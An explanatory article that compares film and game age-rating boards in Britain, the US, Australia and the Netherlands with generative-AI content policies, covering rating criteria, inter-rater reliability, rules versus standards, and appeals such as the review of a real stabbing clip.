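# Age-rating boards and content standards for generative AI

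## What do age-rating boards do, and why compare them with AI content policies?

Age-rating boards assign age ratings to films, series or games, either under a law or by agreement within an industry. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) started in 1912 as the British Board of Film Censors, and Australia set up a Commonwealth Film Censorship Board in 1917. Both have since dropped censorship from their names and moved from deciding what the public may see towards sorting works by audience and leaving most of the choice to viewers and parents.

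Like age-rating boards, companies that build generative AI models (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) now write rules about violence, sex, drugs and strong language. Technology companies have also begun to borrow the boards' vocabulary. In October 2025 Meta announced that its content settings for teenagers on Instagram would be "guided by the PG-13 rating", an American film category, and in March 2026 it agreed to use the term far less, according to the Motion Picture Association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026).

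Age-rating boards are a useful comparison for AI companies because both have to turn a social judgement that people disagree about, such as how much violence suits a twelve-year-old, into decisions that many people or machines can repeat. Boards have worked at this for about a century, and several of them publish their criteria, their decisions and the results of their own checks. Their record is evidence about which kinds of written rule work when hundreds of people have to apply them, though it cannot settle what an AI model ought to produce.

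### Ratings, content elements and content advice

A rating is the category a board gives a work, such as 15 in Britain, M in Australia or PG-13 in the United States. Some ratings are only advisory, while others restrict entry. Under the Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), PG leaves the decision to parents, R requires a parent or guardian to accompany anyone under 17, and NC-17 bars anyone aged 17 or younger.

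To decide a rating, a board looks separately at several kinds of material, called content elements. Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided* lists six: themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. According to Better Internet for Kids, the Dutch system, Kijkwijzer, pairs seven age categories with seven content pictograms.

Content advice is the short text beside a rating that describes what the work contains, such as "Mild violence and coarse language" next to an Australian film's PG. It normally covers only the elements that produced the rating, so an American film rated R for "sexual content" may also contain violence that would have earned no more than a PG-13 on its own. Because games can also let players spend money or interact with strangers, the American games board adds warnings about these features, called "Interactive Elements", to its ratings.

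### The boards

The BBFC is an independent, not-for-profit body whose legal standing depends on the medium. According to the BBFC's *What We Do*, it rates cinema films on behalf of the local authorities that license cinemas, and it rates discs under the Video Recordings Act 1984, while streaming services use its ratings voluntarily. The government designates the board's president, vice presidents and chief executive as the statutory classifiers for discs (BBFC, *Who we are*). Local councils can overrule the board on a cinema film, but the BBFC says they have generally accepted its decisions since the mid-1920s. The board is funded by fees, which it said in 2019 covered its costs and varied with running time.

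In the United States the system is voluntary. The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) is a division of the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the large studios. Members of the association must submit the films they release in American cinemas, but other companies may release films without a rating. Producers and distributors fund CARA through fees based on the film's cost and the company's income. The raters must be parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry, and the studios take no part in individual ratings.

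Australia's Classification Board is a statutory body, independent of government, that works under a 1995 Act. State and territory laws govern how shops and cinemas may sell or show what it has classified. Applicants pay fees, but these recover only part of the cost, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*. The Classification Board (2025) reported fee revenue of about A$1.3 million for 2024–25, down 42% from the previous year, and attributed most of the fall to companies classifying more of their own material.

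Broadcasters, film distributors, cinemas and video retailers founded NICAM, the institute behind the Dutch rating system Kijkwijzer ("viewing guide"), in 1999, and trained coders in the industry have done the rating from the start. In a paper for the Dutch parliament, *inbreng rondetafelgesprek Jongeren en sociale media*, NICAM's director, van Stormbroek (2025), described the institute as the legally recognised body for protecting minors from harmful images under the Media Act. A public regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media, oversees NICAM's own supervision. Participating companies contribute to the cost, and *Evaluatie NICAM*, an official evaluation by Mulder, van Mil and colleagues (2020), put the average at €91 per classification in 2018.

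Three further bodies deal with games:

- The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) rates games in North America. The industry's trade association founded it in 1994 as a non-profit, self-regulatory body. No statute stands behind it: the US Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the law may not restrict the sale of violent games. The board can, however, fine publishers up to $1 million under industry rules, the ESRB states. Since 2012 it has rated digitally delivered games free of charge.
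- Pan European Game Information (PEGI) covers most of Europe. The European games federation developed it, and a not-for-profit Belgian company now runs it, according to PEGI. NICAM checks the ratings for younger children and Britain's Games Rating Authority checks the 12, 16 and 18 ratings, as PEGI explains. In Britain that authority has statutory standing.
- The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) is an alliance that rating authorities formed in 2013 for online games and apps. A developer answers one questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a separate rating for each participating region. It has no general legal force of its own, but Australia has approved its tool under the national scheme.

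Age-rating systems get most of their money from the companies whose works the boards judge, which is one reason the boards stress their independence so heavily. Content review at AI companies is even less independent, since the same company usually writes the policy, applies it and checks the results.

### Where an AI content policy acts

A content policy is the set of written rules on what a generative model may produce, for whom and in what setting. It takes effect in several places. To see how they differ, suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which one character stabs another.

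Training is the first influence on the answer. Developers show the model examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, or reward it for the acceptable ones, until it tends to write some things and decline others. The resulting rule is a tendency in the model's behaviour, so nobody can look it up like a clause in a written policy. Next, the developer, or a business building on the model, places instructions ahead of the conversation. A homework service for children might forbid graphic violence there, while a tool for screenwriters might allow it. Separate filters can check the novelist's request before the model answers, and the scene after the model has written it, and block either. Finally, age settings can make the rules stricter at every stage if the account belongs to a teenager, or if the company's software estimates that it does.

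These layers can conflict. The written policy may allow the stabbing for adults while a filter blocks it because of a few words, and the novelist sees only a refusal. A film board has fewer such conflicts because it judges one finished work. CARA issues a rating only after its raters have seen the completed film. An AI company has to write rules for works that do not exist yet, and it usually decides whether to produce them at all, whereas a board mostly attaches a label. The board's nearest counterpart in AI is therefore the judgement on a single output, made under a written rule.

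The boards' work has also come to look more like the AI companies' at that point. Kijkwijzer's coders answer questions about what a programme shows, and the answers determine the age rating. Australian law now lets companies classify with approved tools, which Australian Classification's *Industry classifications* defines as questionnaires, programs or other interfaces through which "a person or artificial intelligence" can classify content. In Britain, the BBFC used a purpose-built AI tool to flag violence, nudity and language across HBO Max's whole catalogue before the service opened there in March 2026. The work took six months, while staff alone would have needed an estimated 1,570 working days. BBFC officers still decided every final rating.

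### Illegal, harmful, offensive, unsuitable

Arguments about films and about AI output often run together four separate objections, each of which calls for a different response.

Statutes and courts, not ratings, determine whether material is illegal. The American rules state explicitly that NC-17 does not mean "obscene" in the legal sense. A lawful work can still receive the highest rating.

To call material *harmful* is to claim that it has certain effects, such as badly frightening a child or encouraging dangerous imitation. Research can in principle test such a claim. Kijkwijzer covers only possible harm to minors, and Mulder and colleagues stress that it gives no information about suitability or quality. The BBFC lists harm separately from illegality, since it supports adults' freedom to choose content that is legal and "not potentially harmful".

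*Offensive* material provokes disgust or anger but may harm no one, and it matters a lot whether the person went looking for it. Australia's classification code has one principle for protecting minors from material likely to harm or disturb them, and another for protecting everyone from *unsolicited* material that they find offensive. Britain has long had a committee that reviews the covers of videos and DVDs, because a shopper who would never buy the film can still see the box.

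That leaves *unsuitable for an age group*, which is a judgement about fit. CARA's raters start by asking what they would want to know before letting their own child see the film, according to CARA's *About Us*, and they aim for a rating most American parents would accept. A parent may think a film about a bitter divorce is wrong for a six-year-old without believing it would do lasting damage.

These differences affect how an AI model should respond. The company has to withhold illegal output from everyone, but whether a user gets output that is merely unsuitable for children should depend on the user's age. Whether output is offensive depends largely on whether the user asked for it. A novelist who requested a stabbing scene has little reason to object to one, but a user who wanted a bedtime story does. A policy with a single category of "inappropriate content" doesn't distinguish these cases,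 so the people applying it will probably draw the distinctions differently.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

Any rating system can be judged on its reliability and validity. *Reliability* is the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on different days, reach the same result from the same material. *Validity* is the degree to which the system measures what it is meant to measure. A rule that restricted every film with a title longer than three words would be almost perfectly reliable but invalid. Similarly, an AI filter that blocks every text containing the word "kill" is consistent but has poor validity, because it blocks crime novels and chess commentary.

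The Dutch evaluation used both terms, and its evidence shows how hard they are to establish. For reliability, Mulder and colleagues cited an annual test in which coders rate an episode or a film. From 2015 to 2018, the share of coders whose answers matched NICAM's own reference classification ranged from 63% to 85%. Each year's test used only one title, so some of that variation may reflect how difficult the title was. For validity, they relied largely on NICAM's scientific committee, which had found the questionnaire valid, and on complaints, which led to changes in fewer than 0.6% of classifications a year. Neither is strong evidence, because the committee belongs to the institute whose system it was judging, and complaints reveal only the errors that somebody notices and reports.

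The simplest measure of reliability is *exact agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same rating. It can greatly overstate reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters see the same 100 films and each restricts 10, but only 4 films are restricted by both.

| | Rater B restricts | Rater B allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A restricts** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
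| **Rater A allows** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 84 = 88 films, so exact agreement is 88%. But neither rater wanted to restrict 84 of those films. They agree on only 4 of the 16 films that at least one of them wanted to restrict, or 25%.

*Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If both raters had picked their 10 films at random, they would both have restricted a given film with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both have allowed it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could have achieved:

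kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these two raters are a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If each had restricted 50 films and they had disagreed on the same 12, exact agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76.

The BBFC gave its 18 rating to 4% of cinema films in 2025. A rater who never used the 18 would therefore match the board's decision on whether a film was an 18 in 96% of cases, but with a kappa of zero. AI companies face a more extreme version of this problem. The great majority of requests to a general-purpose chatbot are harmless, so a filter that blocked nothing would score very well on exact agreement.

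Basic kappa counts a disagreement between ratings of 12 and 15 as heavily as one between 12 and 18, though weighted versions penalise the larger gap more. Kappa also measures only reliability, so two raters who share a prejudice, or two copies of the same model, can reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong about every film.

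## How do boards turn offence into written criteria?

Boards give their raters quite different kinds of written criteria. Australia's Classification Board uses a scale of impact. The BBFC sets a standard for each kind of material in each age category. CARA combines fixed limits on a few words and acts with looser descriptions of everything else. Kijkwijzer's coders fill in a questionnaire, and a computer program determines the age rating from their answers.

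An invented scene helps to compare them. Two men argue about money in a restaurant kitchen. One grabs a knife, they struggle for about forty seconds, and the blade goes into the other man's side. He cries out, blood soaks through his shirt and drips onto the tiles, and the camera stays on the wound for two seconds. He survives, and the police arrest his attacker. The rest of the film is a quiet family drama with no other violence.

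### Australia: a scale of impact

In Australia, the 1995 Act requires raters to consider "the standards of morality, decency and propriety generally accepted by reasonable adults", along with the work's merit, general character and likely audience. These factors give little guidance on how to rate a specific scene, such as a knife fight. The working criteria are in the Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films 2012*. They still apply, although a 2026 Australian Government consultation, *Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards*, may lead to changes.

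The guidelines set a maximum overall impact for each category: very mild for G, mild for PG, moderate for M, strong for MA 15+ and high for R 18+. The board refuses to classify a film whose impact is very high, which makes the film illegal to sell or screen. Each category also has a limit for each of the six elements. For violence, these limits have fewer conditions as the audience gets older. PG violence must be "mild and infrequent" and justified by context. M allows moderate violence if the context justifies it, MA 15+ requires only that the context justify it, and R 18+ permits violence without either condition.

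Raters estimate impact from how the film presents the material, which the guidelines call its *treatment*. Close-ups, slow motion, special effects, length, repetition and realism can all raise the impact. A verbal reference usually has less impact than a picture, and an incidental depiction may have less than a direct one. Raters also consider the purpose and tone of a sequence and the cumulative effect of all the elements. They assess *context* separately, by asking whether the story or its themes justify the material. The same shot can therefore fall into different categories in a drama about addiction and in a film that uses it for a thrill.

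In the kitchen scene, the realism and the shot of the wound count towards a higher rating, while the lack of slow motion or any other violence counts towards a lower one. The rater has to combine these factors without any set weights and decide whether the total is "moderate" or "strong". That decision determines whether the rating is M, which is only advice, or MA 15+, which is a legal restriction.

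The guidelines define "offensive" as material that causes "outrage or extreme disgust", and they also define "violence". They don't define the words that matter most here, "mild", "moderate" and "strong", so these take their ordinary meaning from the Macquarie Dictionary. A dictionary definition doesn't specify how much blood is moderate, so in practice raters probably learn the scale from training and from the films the board has already rated.

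### The BBFC: a standard for each issue at each age

The BBFC has standards for nine content issues, including violence, threat and horror, language, sex, drugs and discrimination. For each issue it describes what is acceptable in each category. The BBFC's *Guide to Violence* sets out the whole ladder for one of them:

| Category | Standard for violence |
|---|---|
| U | Very mild, and justified by context, such as comedy or animation |
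| PG | Mild; any sight of blood should be brief |
| 12A/12 | Moderate, without dwelling on detail; occasional blood and injuries |
| 15 | Strong, but without sustained focus on pain or suffering |
| 18 | Adults are free to choose, unless the material risks harm |

At every rating level, raters consider how detailed and frequent the violence is, its context, and whether it is realistic, stylised, comic or fantastical. The board also considers whether a work glamorises weapons that are easy to get hold of, such as knives. It is wary of realistic violence in places where children should feel safe, such as home or school, so moving the fight from a restaurant to a family's kitchen could count against a low rating.

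A realistic stabbing seems too strong for PG, which leaves 12A or 15. The use of a knife doesn't decide between them, because the BBFC's *Star Wars* (2026) entry, for *The Mandalorian and Grogu*, includes stabbings under "moderate violence", the level its guide allows at 12A. But that film is science fiction, and the kitchen scene lacks that distance from real life. The rater has to decide whether two seconds on a wound counts as dwelling on detail.

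The BBFC also publishes case studies, which show how much tone can affect a rating. *The Suicide Squad* (2021) contains stabbings, beheadings and bodies torn apart, yet it received a 15 because its comedy and fantasy reduced the impact. Members of the public agreed with the 15 when the board later tested the film with them. *Once Upon a Time… in Hollywood* (2019) is also darkly comic, but the board gave it an 18 because one of its heroes slams a woman's head against walls and furniture until much of her face caves in. The kitchen scene has far less gore than *The Suicide Squad* but could still get a 15, since nothing in it is funny or fantastical.

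### CARA: fixed limits beside open descriptions

The Motion Picture Association's rules for CARA contain several *threshold rules*, criteria that fix an outcome when a stated fact is present. A single "harsher sexually-derived" word, used as an expletive, requires at least a PG-13. A second use requires an R, and so does one use in a sexual sense. Any drug use initially requires at least a PG-13, as does more than brief nudity. A film's theme alone cannot raise its rating above PG-13.

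As an exception to the language rule, raters can keep a film at PG-13 by a special two-thirds vote if they think most American parents would accept that rating because of how the film uses the words or because the words are inconspicuous. The rules include no such vote for drug use.

CARA uses an *open standard* for violence, a criterion that takes judgement to apply. A PG-13 film may contain violence, "but generally not both realistic and extreme or persistent violence". A film can therefore be rated PG-13 with realistic violence if it is brief and not extreme, or with a lot of violence if it isn't realistic.

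The Motion Picture Association's *Common Descriptor Elements*, a guide for parents, now gives more detail. Deseret News (2025) described its quiet release online as "uncharacteristically transparent", since the association had disclosed little about how raters assess films. According to the guide, PG films usually show no blood or visible wounds. PG-13 films may show some blood with "little to no lingering details", and may contain stronger scenes if these are infrequent. R films usually show evident injuries, such as stab wounds. The kitchen scene fits the PG-13 description because it is the film's only violent scene, but it also fits the R description because the camera lingers on a stab wound. The raters therefore have to rely on what they think most parents would want.

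If the wounded man shouts the F-word when the knife goes in, the film needs at least a PG-13, which it probably needed anyway. A second shout makes the film an R unless two-thirds of the raters vote otherwise, but a second stabbing has no automatic effect on the rating.

Even the language rule needs some judgement about which words are sexual. CARA's McMahon told NBC Los Angeles that one compound of "mother", previously treated as sexual, now counts as an ordinary expletive, so a PG-13 film can contain it once. The vote also seems to have some effect, since a PG-13 film may, according to the guide for parents, have one F-word and "although not the norm, possibly one or two more".

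### Kijkwijzer: questions about what is on screen

According to a Kijkwijzer factsheet, violence on screen can harm children by encouraging aggression, dulling their reactions to further violence, or frightening them. The rating for violence depends on how realistic the violence is, how much the film shows of its consequences (blood, serious injuries, mutilation), and how far it is punished in the film.

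According to a 2014 Kijkwijzer leaflet, a program uses the coders' answers to work out a set of icons and a separate age rating for each subject, such as violence, fear or coarse language. The highest of these ratings becomes the label for the whole film, according to an older Kijkwijzer explanation.

According to version 4.1 of NICAM's form, most of its questions concern what is visible on the screen and some concern sound. A coder can skip the remaining questions by declaring a programme completely harmless, but only if absolutely certain that nothing in it, including the language, could do harm.

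The form has changed over the years, but in earlier versions coders answered detailed questions about violence. They reported whether slow motion, close-ups or added sound effects emphasised its impact. They also reported whether visible violence caused visible injuries, excluding any that would need only a plaster, and whether any of the injuries were severe, such as gushing blood, cut throats or severed limbs. The instructions stressed that coders should judge the severity of the injury, not the act, so an attempted killing that left only a scratch would not count. The available answers to the question about severe injuries were "never" and "one time or more often", so one severe wound and twenty produced the same answer.

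For the kitchen scene, most of the answers are easy. The violence is realistic, there is a visible injury, and the police arrest the attacker. It is harder to decide whether a shirt soaked in blood is close enough to "gushing blood" to make the wound severe. That is still a judgement, but a much smaller one than deciding whether a whole film has moderate or strong impact.

The Flemish public broadcaster VRT (2024) uses similar ideas in its booklet on age labels. Even cartoon violence can get a 12+ or 16+ label if it is visible, intrusive and realistic and causes serious injury. One example is a cartoon character who is stabbed on screen, bleeds and is clearly in pain.

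Kijkwijzer's three features for violence don't cover whether the story justifies the scene, which is a central question in Australia. If a serious drama and a lowbrow thriller contained the same forty-second violent scene, followed by the same arrest, a Kijkwijzer coder would probably give the same answers about both.

| System | Facts that matter in the kitchen scene | Main judgement | Plausible result |
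|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Detail, length, repetition, realism, purpose, tone | Is the impact moderate or strong, and does the story justify it? | M or MA 15+ |
| BBFC | Strength, blood, injury detail, tone, accessible weapon | Does the shot of the wound dwell on detail? | 12A or 15 |
| CARA | Realism, blood, lingering detail, frequency | Would most parents think it needs an R? | PG-13 or R |
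| Kijkwijzer | Realism, visible injuries, close-ups, punishment | Is the wound severe? | 12 or 16 |

The results are estimates from the written criteria, because no board has rated this film. In each system the scene falls near a boundary between ratings, and the final step depends on a word that the criteria only partly define.

### What threshold rules and open standards cost

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), using speed limits as an illustration. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a law against driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard. For Kaplow, they differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers decide in advance what counts as too fast under the rule, whereas a court decides after the driving has happened under the standard.

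This affects who does the work and how often. A rule is expensive to write, because somebody has to think through the cases in advance, but each use of it is cheap. A standard is quick to write and expensive to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule takes 200 hours to write and 1 hour to apply to each film, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and 4 hours to apply. For *n* films the rule costs 200 + *n* hours and the standard costs 20 + 4*n*. The rule becomes cheaper once

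*n* > (200 − 20) / (4 − 1) = 60.

Boards apply the criteria when they make official decisions, and producers apply them each time they try to work out what rating a script will get.

Kaplow's argument fits the way boards have divided their work. In 2024–25 Australia's board made only 829 decisions itself, while the International Age Rating Coalition's questionnaire for games produced 394,619, according to the Classification Board (2026). A board can spend a few hours debating a major film that millions of people will see, but it could not discuss context and tone for each of nearly 400,000 games.

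Rules are also predictable. An editor can count the expletives in a film and remove one before sending it to CARA, but cannot know whether trimming a shot of a wound from two seconds to one would change an R to a PG-13. CARA reduces this uncertainty by letting producers ask its chairperson to look at a script or a few scenes in advance, though the raters never take the chairperson's advice into account.

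A film can follow a rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. Under CARA's count, a gentle drama in which a grieving widower uses the same expletive twice starts at R. A thriller in which a murderer whispers that word once to a terrified victim can be a PG-13 as far as language goes. Most parents would surely worry more about the thriller. The rule uses the number of expletives to estimate how much the language would bother parents, and that number is sometimes a poor measure.

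Kaplow warned against blaming this entirely on rules, because people often compare a simple rule with a sophisticated standard. A rule can have many conditions. CARA's language rule already treats a sexual use differently from an expletive, and Kijkwijzer's questionnaire goes much further, with separate questions about realism, injuries and camera work. Detailed rules can follow their purpose quite closely, but they take more effort to write and learn, and they cannot cover a case nobody thought of.

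Open standards can handle the widower and the murderer sensibly, but the result depends on who applies them. The Australian Government's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025), a review by the Social Research Centre and its partner Mettlesome, called the language of the guidelines ambiguous and open to "broad interpretation and potential bias". For example, it said that sex scenes that did not involve a man and a woman were "often automatically considered higher impact". The board replied in 2026 that it classifies all content consistently, whatever the characteristics of the communities represented.

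The review relied on surveys, workshops and interviews with more than 35 stakeholder groups. These are good evidence that people find the wording unclear or distrust it, but they don't measure how much ratings vary as a result. Measuring that would require comparing ratings of scenes that differ only in who takes part. The board nevertheless supported clearer definitions, particularly for terms that differ between the guidelines for films, games and publications.

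### How boards combine the two

All four systems mix rules and standards in different proportions. Australia's film guidelines are mostly open standards, with some firm prohibitions. PG films may not contain sexual violence, however mild or well justified. At R 18+ the general rule for sex is "simulation, yes – the real thing, no". Boards seem to prefer fixed limits where they think almost no context could change their decision, or where the relevant fact is easy to establish.

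Gambling in games is a newer example. Under changes set out in the Australian Government's *Stronger classifications to protect children from gambling content in video games*, games with paid loot boxes (purchases with a random reward) must be rated at least M, and games with simulated gambling must be rated R 18+. A rater cannot give a game a lower rating because they think its loot boxes are harmless. The rule is also easy for developers to apply when filling in a questionnaire, since they presumably know whether players can pay for a random prize.

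The board's own position shows that the choice depends on the material. In its 2026 submission, it argued that interactivity should count as a factor that raises or lowers impact, but should not automatically fix a category. It also asked the government to consider mandatory minimum ratings for games with features such as online chat or unmoderated user-made content. A plausible reason for the difference is that raters can play a violent scene and judge how much the player's control adds to its impact, whereas with chat they can check that the feature exists but cannot judge conversations that strangers have not had yet.

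CARA works in the other direction, starting with a count and letting raters depart from it only by a two-thirds majority. Because a simple majority can't override the count, the rule stays predictable in most cases, but raters can still avoid a result that would look absurd.

The BBFC's worked cases help distributors predict its ratings. A standard becomes more like a rule as decisions under it accumulate, a point Kaplow made about legal precedent. A distributor who knows that *The Suicide Squad* was rated 15, and why, has a fair idea of what to expect for a similar film. But the board does not treat its wording as binding in every detail. It describes its guidelines as "not a legal document" and wants people to follow their spirit as well as their letter.

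Kijkwijzer has the most rule-like design, since a fixed calculation converts a coder's answers into an age rating. But the questions still contain small standards, such as "severe" and "realistic", that coders must interpret. Splitting one large judgement into several small ones makes it easier to find where two coders disagree. They can compare their answers and see, for example, that only one of them considered a wound severe. Two Australian raters who disagree about "moderate impact" may need a longer discussion to find the cause.

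### What a single age label loses

Whatever method a board uses, its label compresses a lot of information. In Kijkwijzer, the highest age for any subject becomes the label, so a film rated 12 for violence alone has the same age on its poster as one rated 12 for violence, fear and language.

The Australian website gives an idea of how much detail a single rating loses. It can show the impact of each of six elements on a six-level scale from none to high, which makes 6⁶ = 46,656 possible profiles but only five ordinary ratings, from G to R 18+. If the rating simply followed the strongest element, 5⁶ − 4⁶ = 11,529 profiles would be MA 15+, though in practice raters also consider the cumulative effect. One of these profiles belongs to a 2025 bonus disc for the horror film *Until Dawn*. The Australian Classification entry shows themes and violence at MA 15+ level, moderate language, and no sex,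 nudity or drug use. A parent who minds violence but not swearing needs the profile, because the label would be the same if the levels for violence and language were swapped.

Content advice restores some of this information in a few words. The BBFC gave both *Suicide Squad* films a 15, but its advice for the first, in 2016, was "sustained threat, moderate violence", while its advice for the sequel was "strong bloody violence, gore, language, brief drug misuse". The rating alone would not have told viewers of the first film that the sequel was more violent.

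Australia has loosened the usual practice of limiting content advice to the material that determined the rating. In a 2022 government survey of 2,000 people, 84% agreed that advice should cover content some people could find distressing. The Classification Board then decided to mention certain content even when it is not the strongest in the film. If a film has violence at MA 15+ level and blood and gore only at M level, the advice now names both.

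Raters must use the same words in the same way for their advice to be comparable between films. Australian raters choose from an official list of terms, and a new list took effect on 12 December 2025 (Australian Government, 2025). The board says its latest revision removed genre terms from the themes element and gave more prominence to subjects such as suicide, self-harm and mental health. It opposes the 2025 review's proposal to add icons, partly because an icon for a subject like suicide would itself be sensitive.

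CARA's vocabulary makes fine distinctions. "Bloody violence" means that the film focuses on the blood. "Strong violence" is particularly brutal or harsh, and any blood is incidental. "Strong bloody violence" means that much of the violence is both. The slash in "strong/bloody violence", which few parents are likely to understand, means that some scenes are strong and others bloody, but that much of the violence is not both at once.

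## How is a rating decided, and how often do people agree with it?

The rating of a borderline scene like the restaurant stabbing depends on who watches it and how they resolve disagreements. *Good Luck to You, Leo Grande*, a British comic drama about a widow who hires a young male sex worker, divided two Australian boards.

Australia's Classification Board rated the film MA 15+ for "strong sex scenes". The distributor, Roadshow Films, applied for a review on 9 June 2022. The Classification Review Board is a separate statutory body that meets only when it receives an application. Three of its members took up the case on 30 June. They considered Roadshow's written and spoken arguments, watched the film and unanimously lowered its rating to M, an advisory category, according to the Review Board's *Review of Classification Board's decision* (2022).

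Its reasons go through the film element by element. The members counted about six uses of the F-word and its variants, none of them aggressive. They described a montage of sex in various positions, a brief side view of male genitals and another montage with full-frontal female nudity. In each case they found the impact "no higher than moderate", often because the story justified the material. But they said little about why the sex scenes were moderate and not strong, which seems to be the main point on which the two boards disagreed.

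### Who watches, and who settles a split

In the United States, at least five CARA raters must see a film, and CARA tries to use an odd number to avoid ties, its chair told NBC Los Angeles. Each rater votes alone as soon as the film ends. A senior rater then leads a discussion, and a simple majority decides the rating and the content advice, according to CARA's *Resources & FAQs*. Each rater then fills in a second ballot listing the content behind their choice. CARA keeps all the ballots confidential, so the public never learns how close a vote was.

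CARA's parent raters must have a child aged between five and fifteen when they join. CARA keeps all but the senior raters anonymous to protect them from pressure. The chairperson trains the raters in the standards that most American parents apply.

The BBFC hires people with experience in fields such as media regulation, law, film or child development, and trains them at length. Two of these compliance officers watch each cinema film together, while one usually handles a disc or streaming title, according to the BBFC's *Student FAQs*. They tag swearing, violence and other issues as they watch, then write a short report and recommend a rating. A manager approves most recommendations. If the officers are in doubt, or the film is borderline, the decision can go up as far as the chief executive, president and vice presidents, according to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. CARA settles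 its hardest cases by vote instead.

The BBFC also publishes the minutes of these senior officials' monthly meetings. In March 2024 they discussed a clip from the thriller *Saltburn* in which a student undresses and grinds against a fresh grave. They thought the film was on the borderline between 15 and 18 but that its darkly comic tone was enough for a 15, according to the BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024). At the same meeting they accepted a 15 for *The Rev*, a crime documentary with a close-up of what appears to be a real severed penis, because the shot was brief and the context was factual. The minutes give the main argument in each case but not a vote count.

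Australia's Classification Board writes a report on each decision. The report form, as shown in the Board's *Decision Report* on *Black Panther*, includes a senior panellist's confirmation that the report reflects the decision "and any minority opinions". Researchers with enough of these reports could count how often the Board splits, which they can't do for CARA because its ballots are secret.

The boards also differ in whose opinion they try to predict. CARA looks to the majority of parents. In Australia, the Federal Court held in *Adultshop.Com Ltd v Members of the Classification Review Board* (2007) that the test of whether material would offend a reasonable adult is "not mechanistic or simply majoritarian", and that decision-makers have to consider the views of a diverse community. A survey in which 57% of parents wanted an R would be close to decisive under CARA's test, but an Australian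 board could give weight to the other 43%.

### Who may appeal

Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal against a CARA rating, and only to seek the next less restrictive one. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film should have been an R cannot appeal. The appeals board consists mainly of people from studios and cinema companies, with some places for independent distributors and outside organisations. Members must step aside if their company has an interest in the film.

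The appeal hearing begins with a screening, after which each side has fifteen minutes to speak and ten to reply. Neither side may mention the film's expected earnings or its ratings abroad. They may cite the American ratings of other films, but the chair warns members that such comparisons can mislead. Members can overturn a rating only if two-thirds of those voting find it "clearly erroneous", a much stricter standard than preferring another rating.

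CARA reviews 500 to 600 films a year and usually faces fewer than five appeals (CARA, 2024). Its appeals board upheld the R for *The 4:30 Movie* in 2024 (CARA, 2024). A year earlier, the board overturned the R for *Asteroid City*, according to CARA's list of announcements. The appeal rate may be below 1% because nearly everyone accepts the ratings, because the test on appeal is hard to meet, or because distributors find it easier to cut a few seconds and resubmit.

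The BBFC's *Terms and conditions* give British distributors 42 days to appeal against a video rating. Australia lets a much wider range of people challenge a rating. The government minister, the applicant, the publisher or any "person aggrieved" by a decision can ask for a review. In 2004, a majority of the Review Board accepted the Australian Family Association, a campaign group, as a person aggrieved by the rating of the film *Anatomy of Hell* (Classification Review Board, 2004). The association also took part in the review of *9 Songs*, where the distributor brought two expert witnesses and a majority of the board lowered the film's rating from X to R (Classification Review Board, 2005).

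Australian courts can also set aside a review if the Review Board gets the law wrong. In one case about a publication, Justice Jackman of the Federal Court quashed a majority decision from July 2023 and ordered the Review Board to redo the review.

### Two appeals over real violence

The best-documented recent appeal concerns a 28-second clip, which the Australian scheme treats as a film. The clip is train security footage of a man stabbing a passenger, Iryna Zarutska, to death. The weapon is blurred, but her collapse and the blood are visible. In September 2025 the Classification Board refused to classify the clip. X Corp, which runs the social network X, applied for a review, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, defended the refusal.

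The guidelines require refusal if a film contains a "gratuitous, exploitative or offensive" depiction of real violence that is very detailed or has a high impact. X Corp argued that high impact alone was therefore not enough for refusal. It said the footage had prompted a wide public debate and had led North Carolina to change its criminal law. It asked for a rating of R 18+ at most, so that adults could decide for themselves.

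The Commissioner replied that the clip showed a real murder at close range and that the blur did not stop viewers from understanding it. Public debate did not require this much detail. Whoever released the footage could have ended it before the attack or blurred it more fully, so the Commissioner considered including the whole killing gratuitous.

Two of the three members sided with X Corp, according to the Classification Review Board's *Review of Classification Board's decision to classify the film eSafety INV-2025-05242 (28”)* (2025). They agreed that the impact was high because the death was real. But the attack was brief and partly obscured, and the footage had no close-ups, slow motion or replays. They considered the footage a factual record by a camera that was "a chance observer". They refused to consider that children might come across it online, because that argument would make the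 R 18+ category meaningless.

The third member would have upheld the refusal. This member accepted that the attack was not excessively prolonged or detailed, but found its impact *very* high because the victim was helpless and the viewer realises only slowly that she is dying. The member also thought that releasing the footage without the consent of the people in it might be exploitative. A more detailed description of the clip would not have settled the disagreement, because the members largely agreed about what it showed and differed over how much it mattered.

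The Review Board reached the same result, also on split votes, for two other clips that day. Five months later, X Corp returned with a 73-second film of the aftermath of the mass shooting at Bondi on 14 December 2025 and asked the Review Board to follow its earlier reasoning. This time a majority refused classification and a minority favoured R 18+ (Classification Review Board, 2026).

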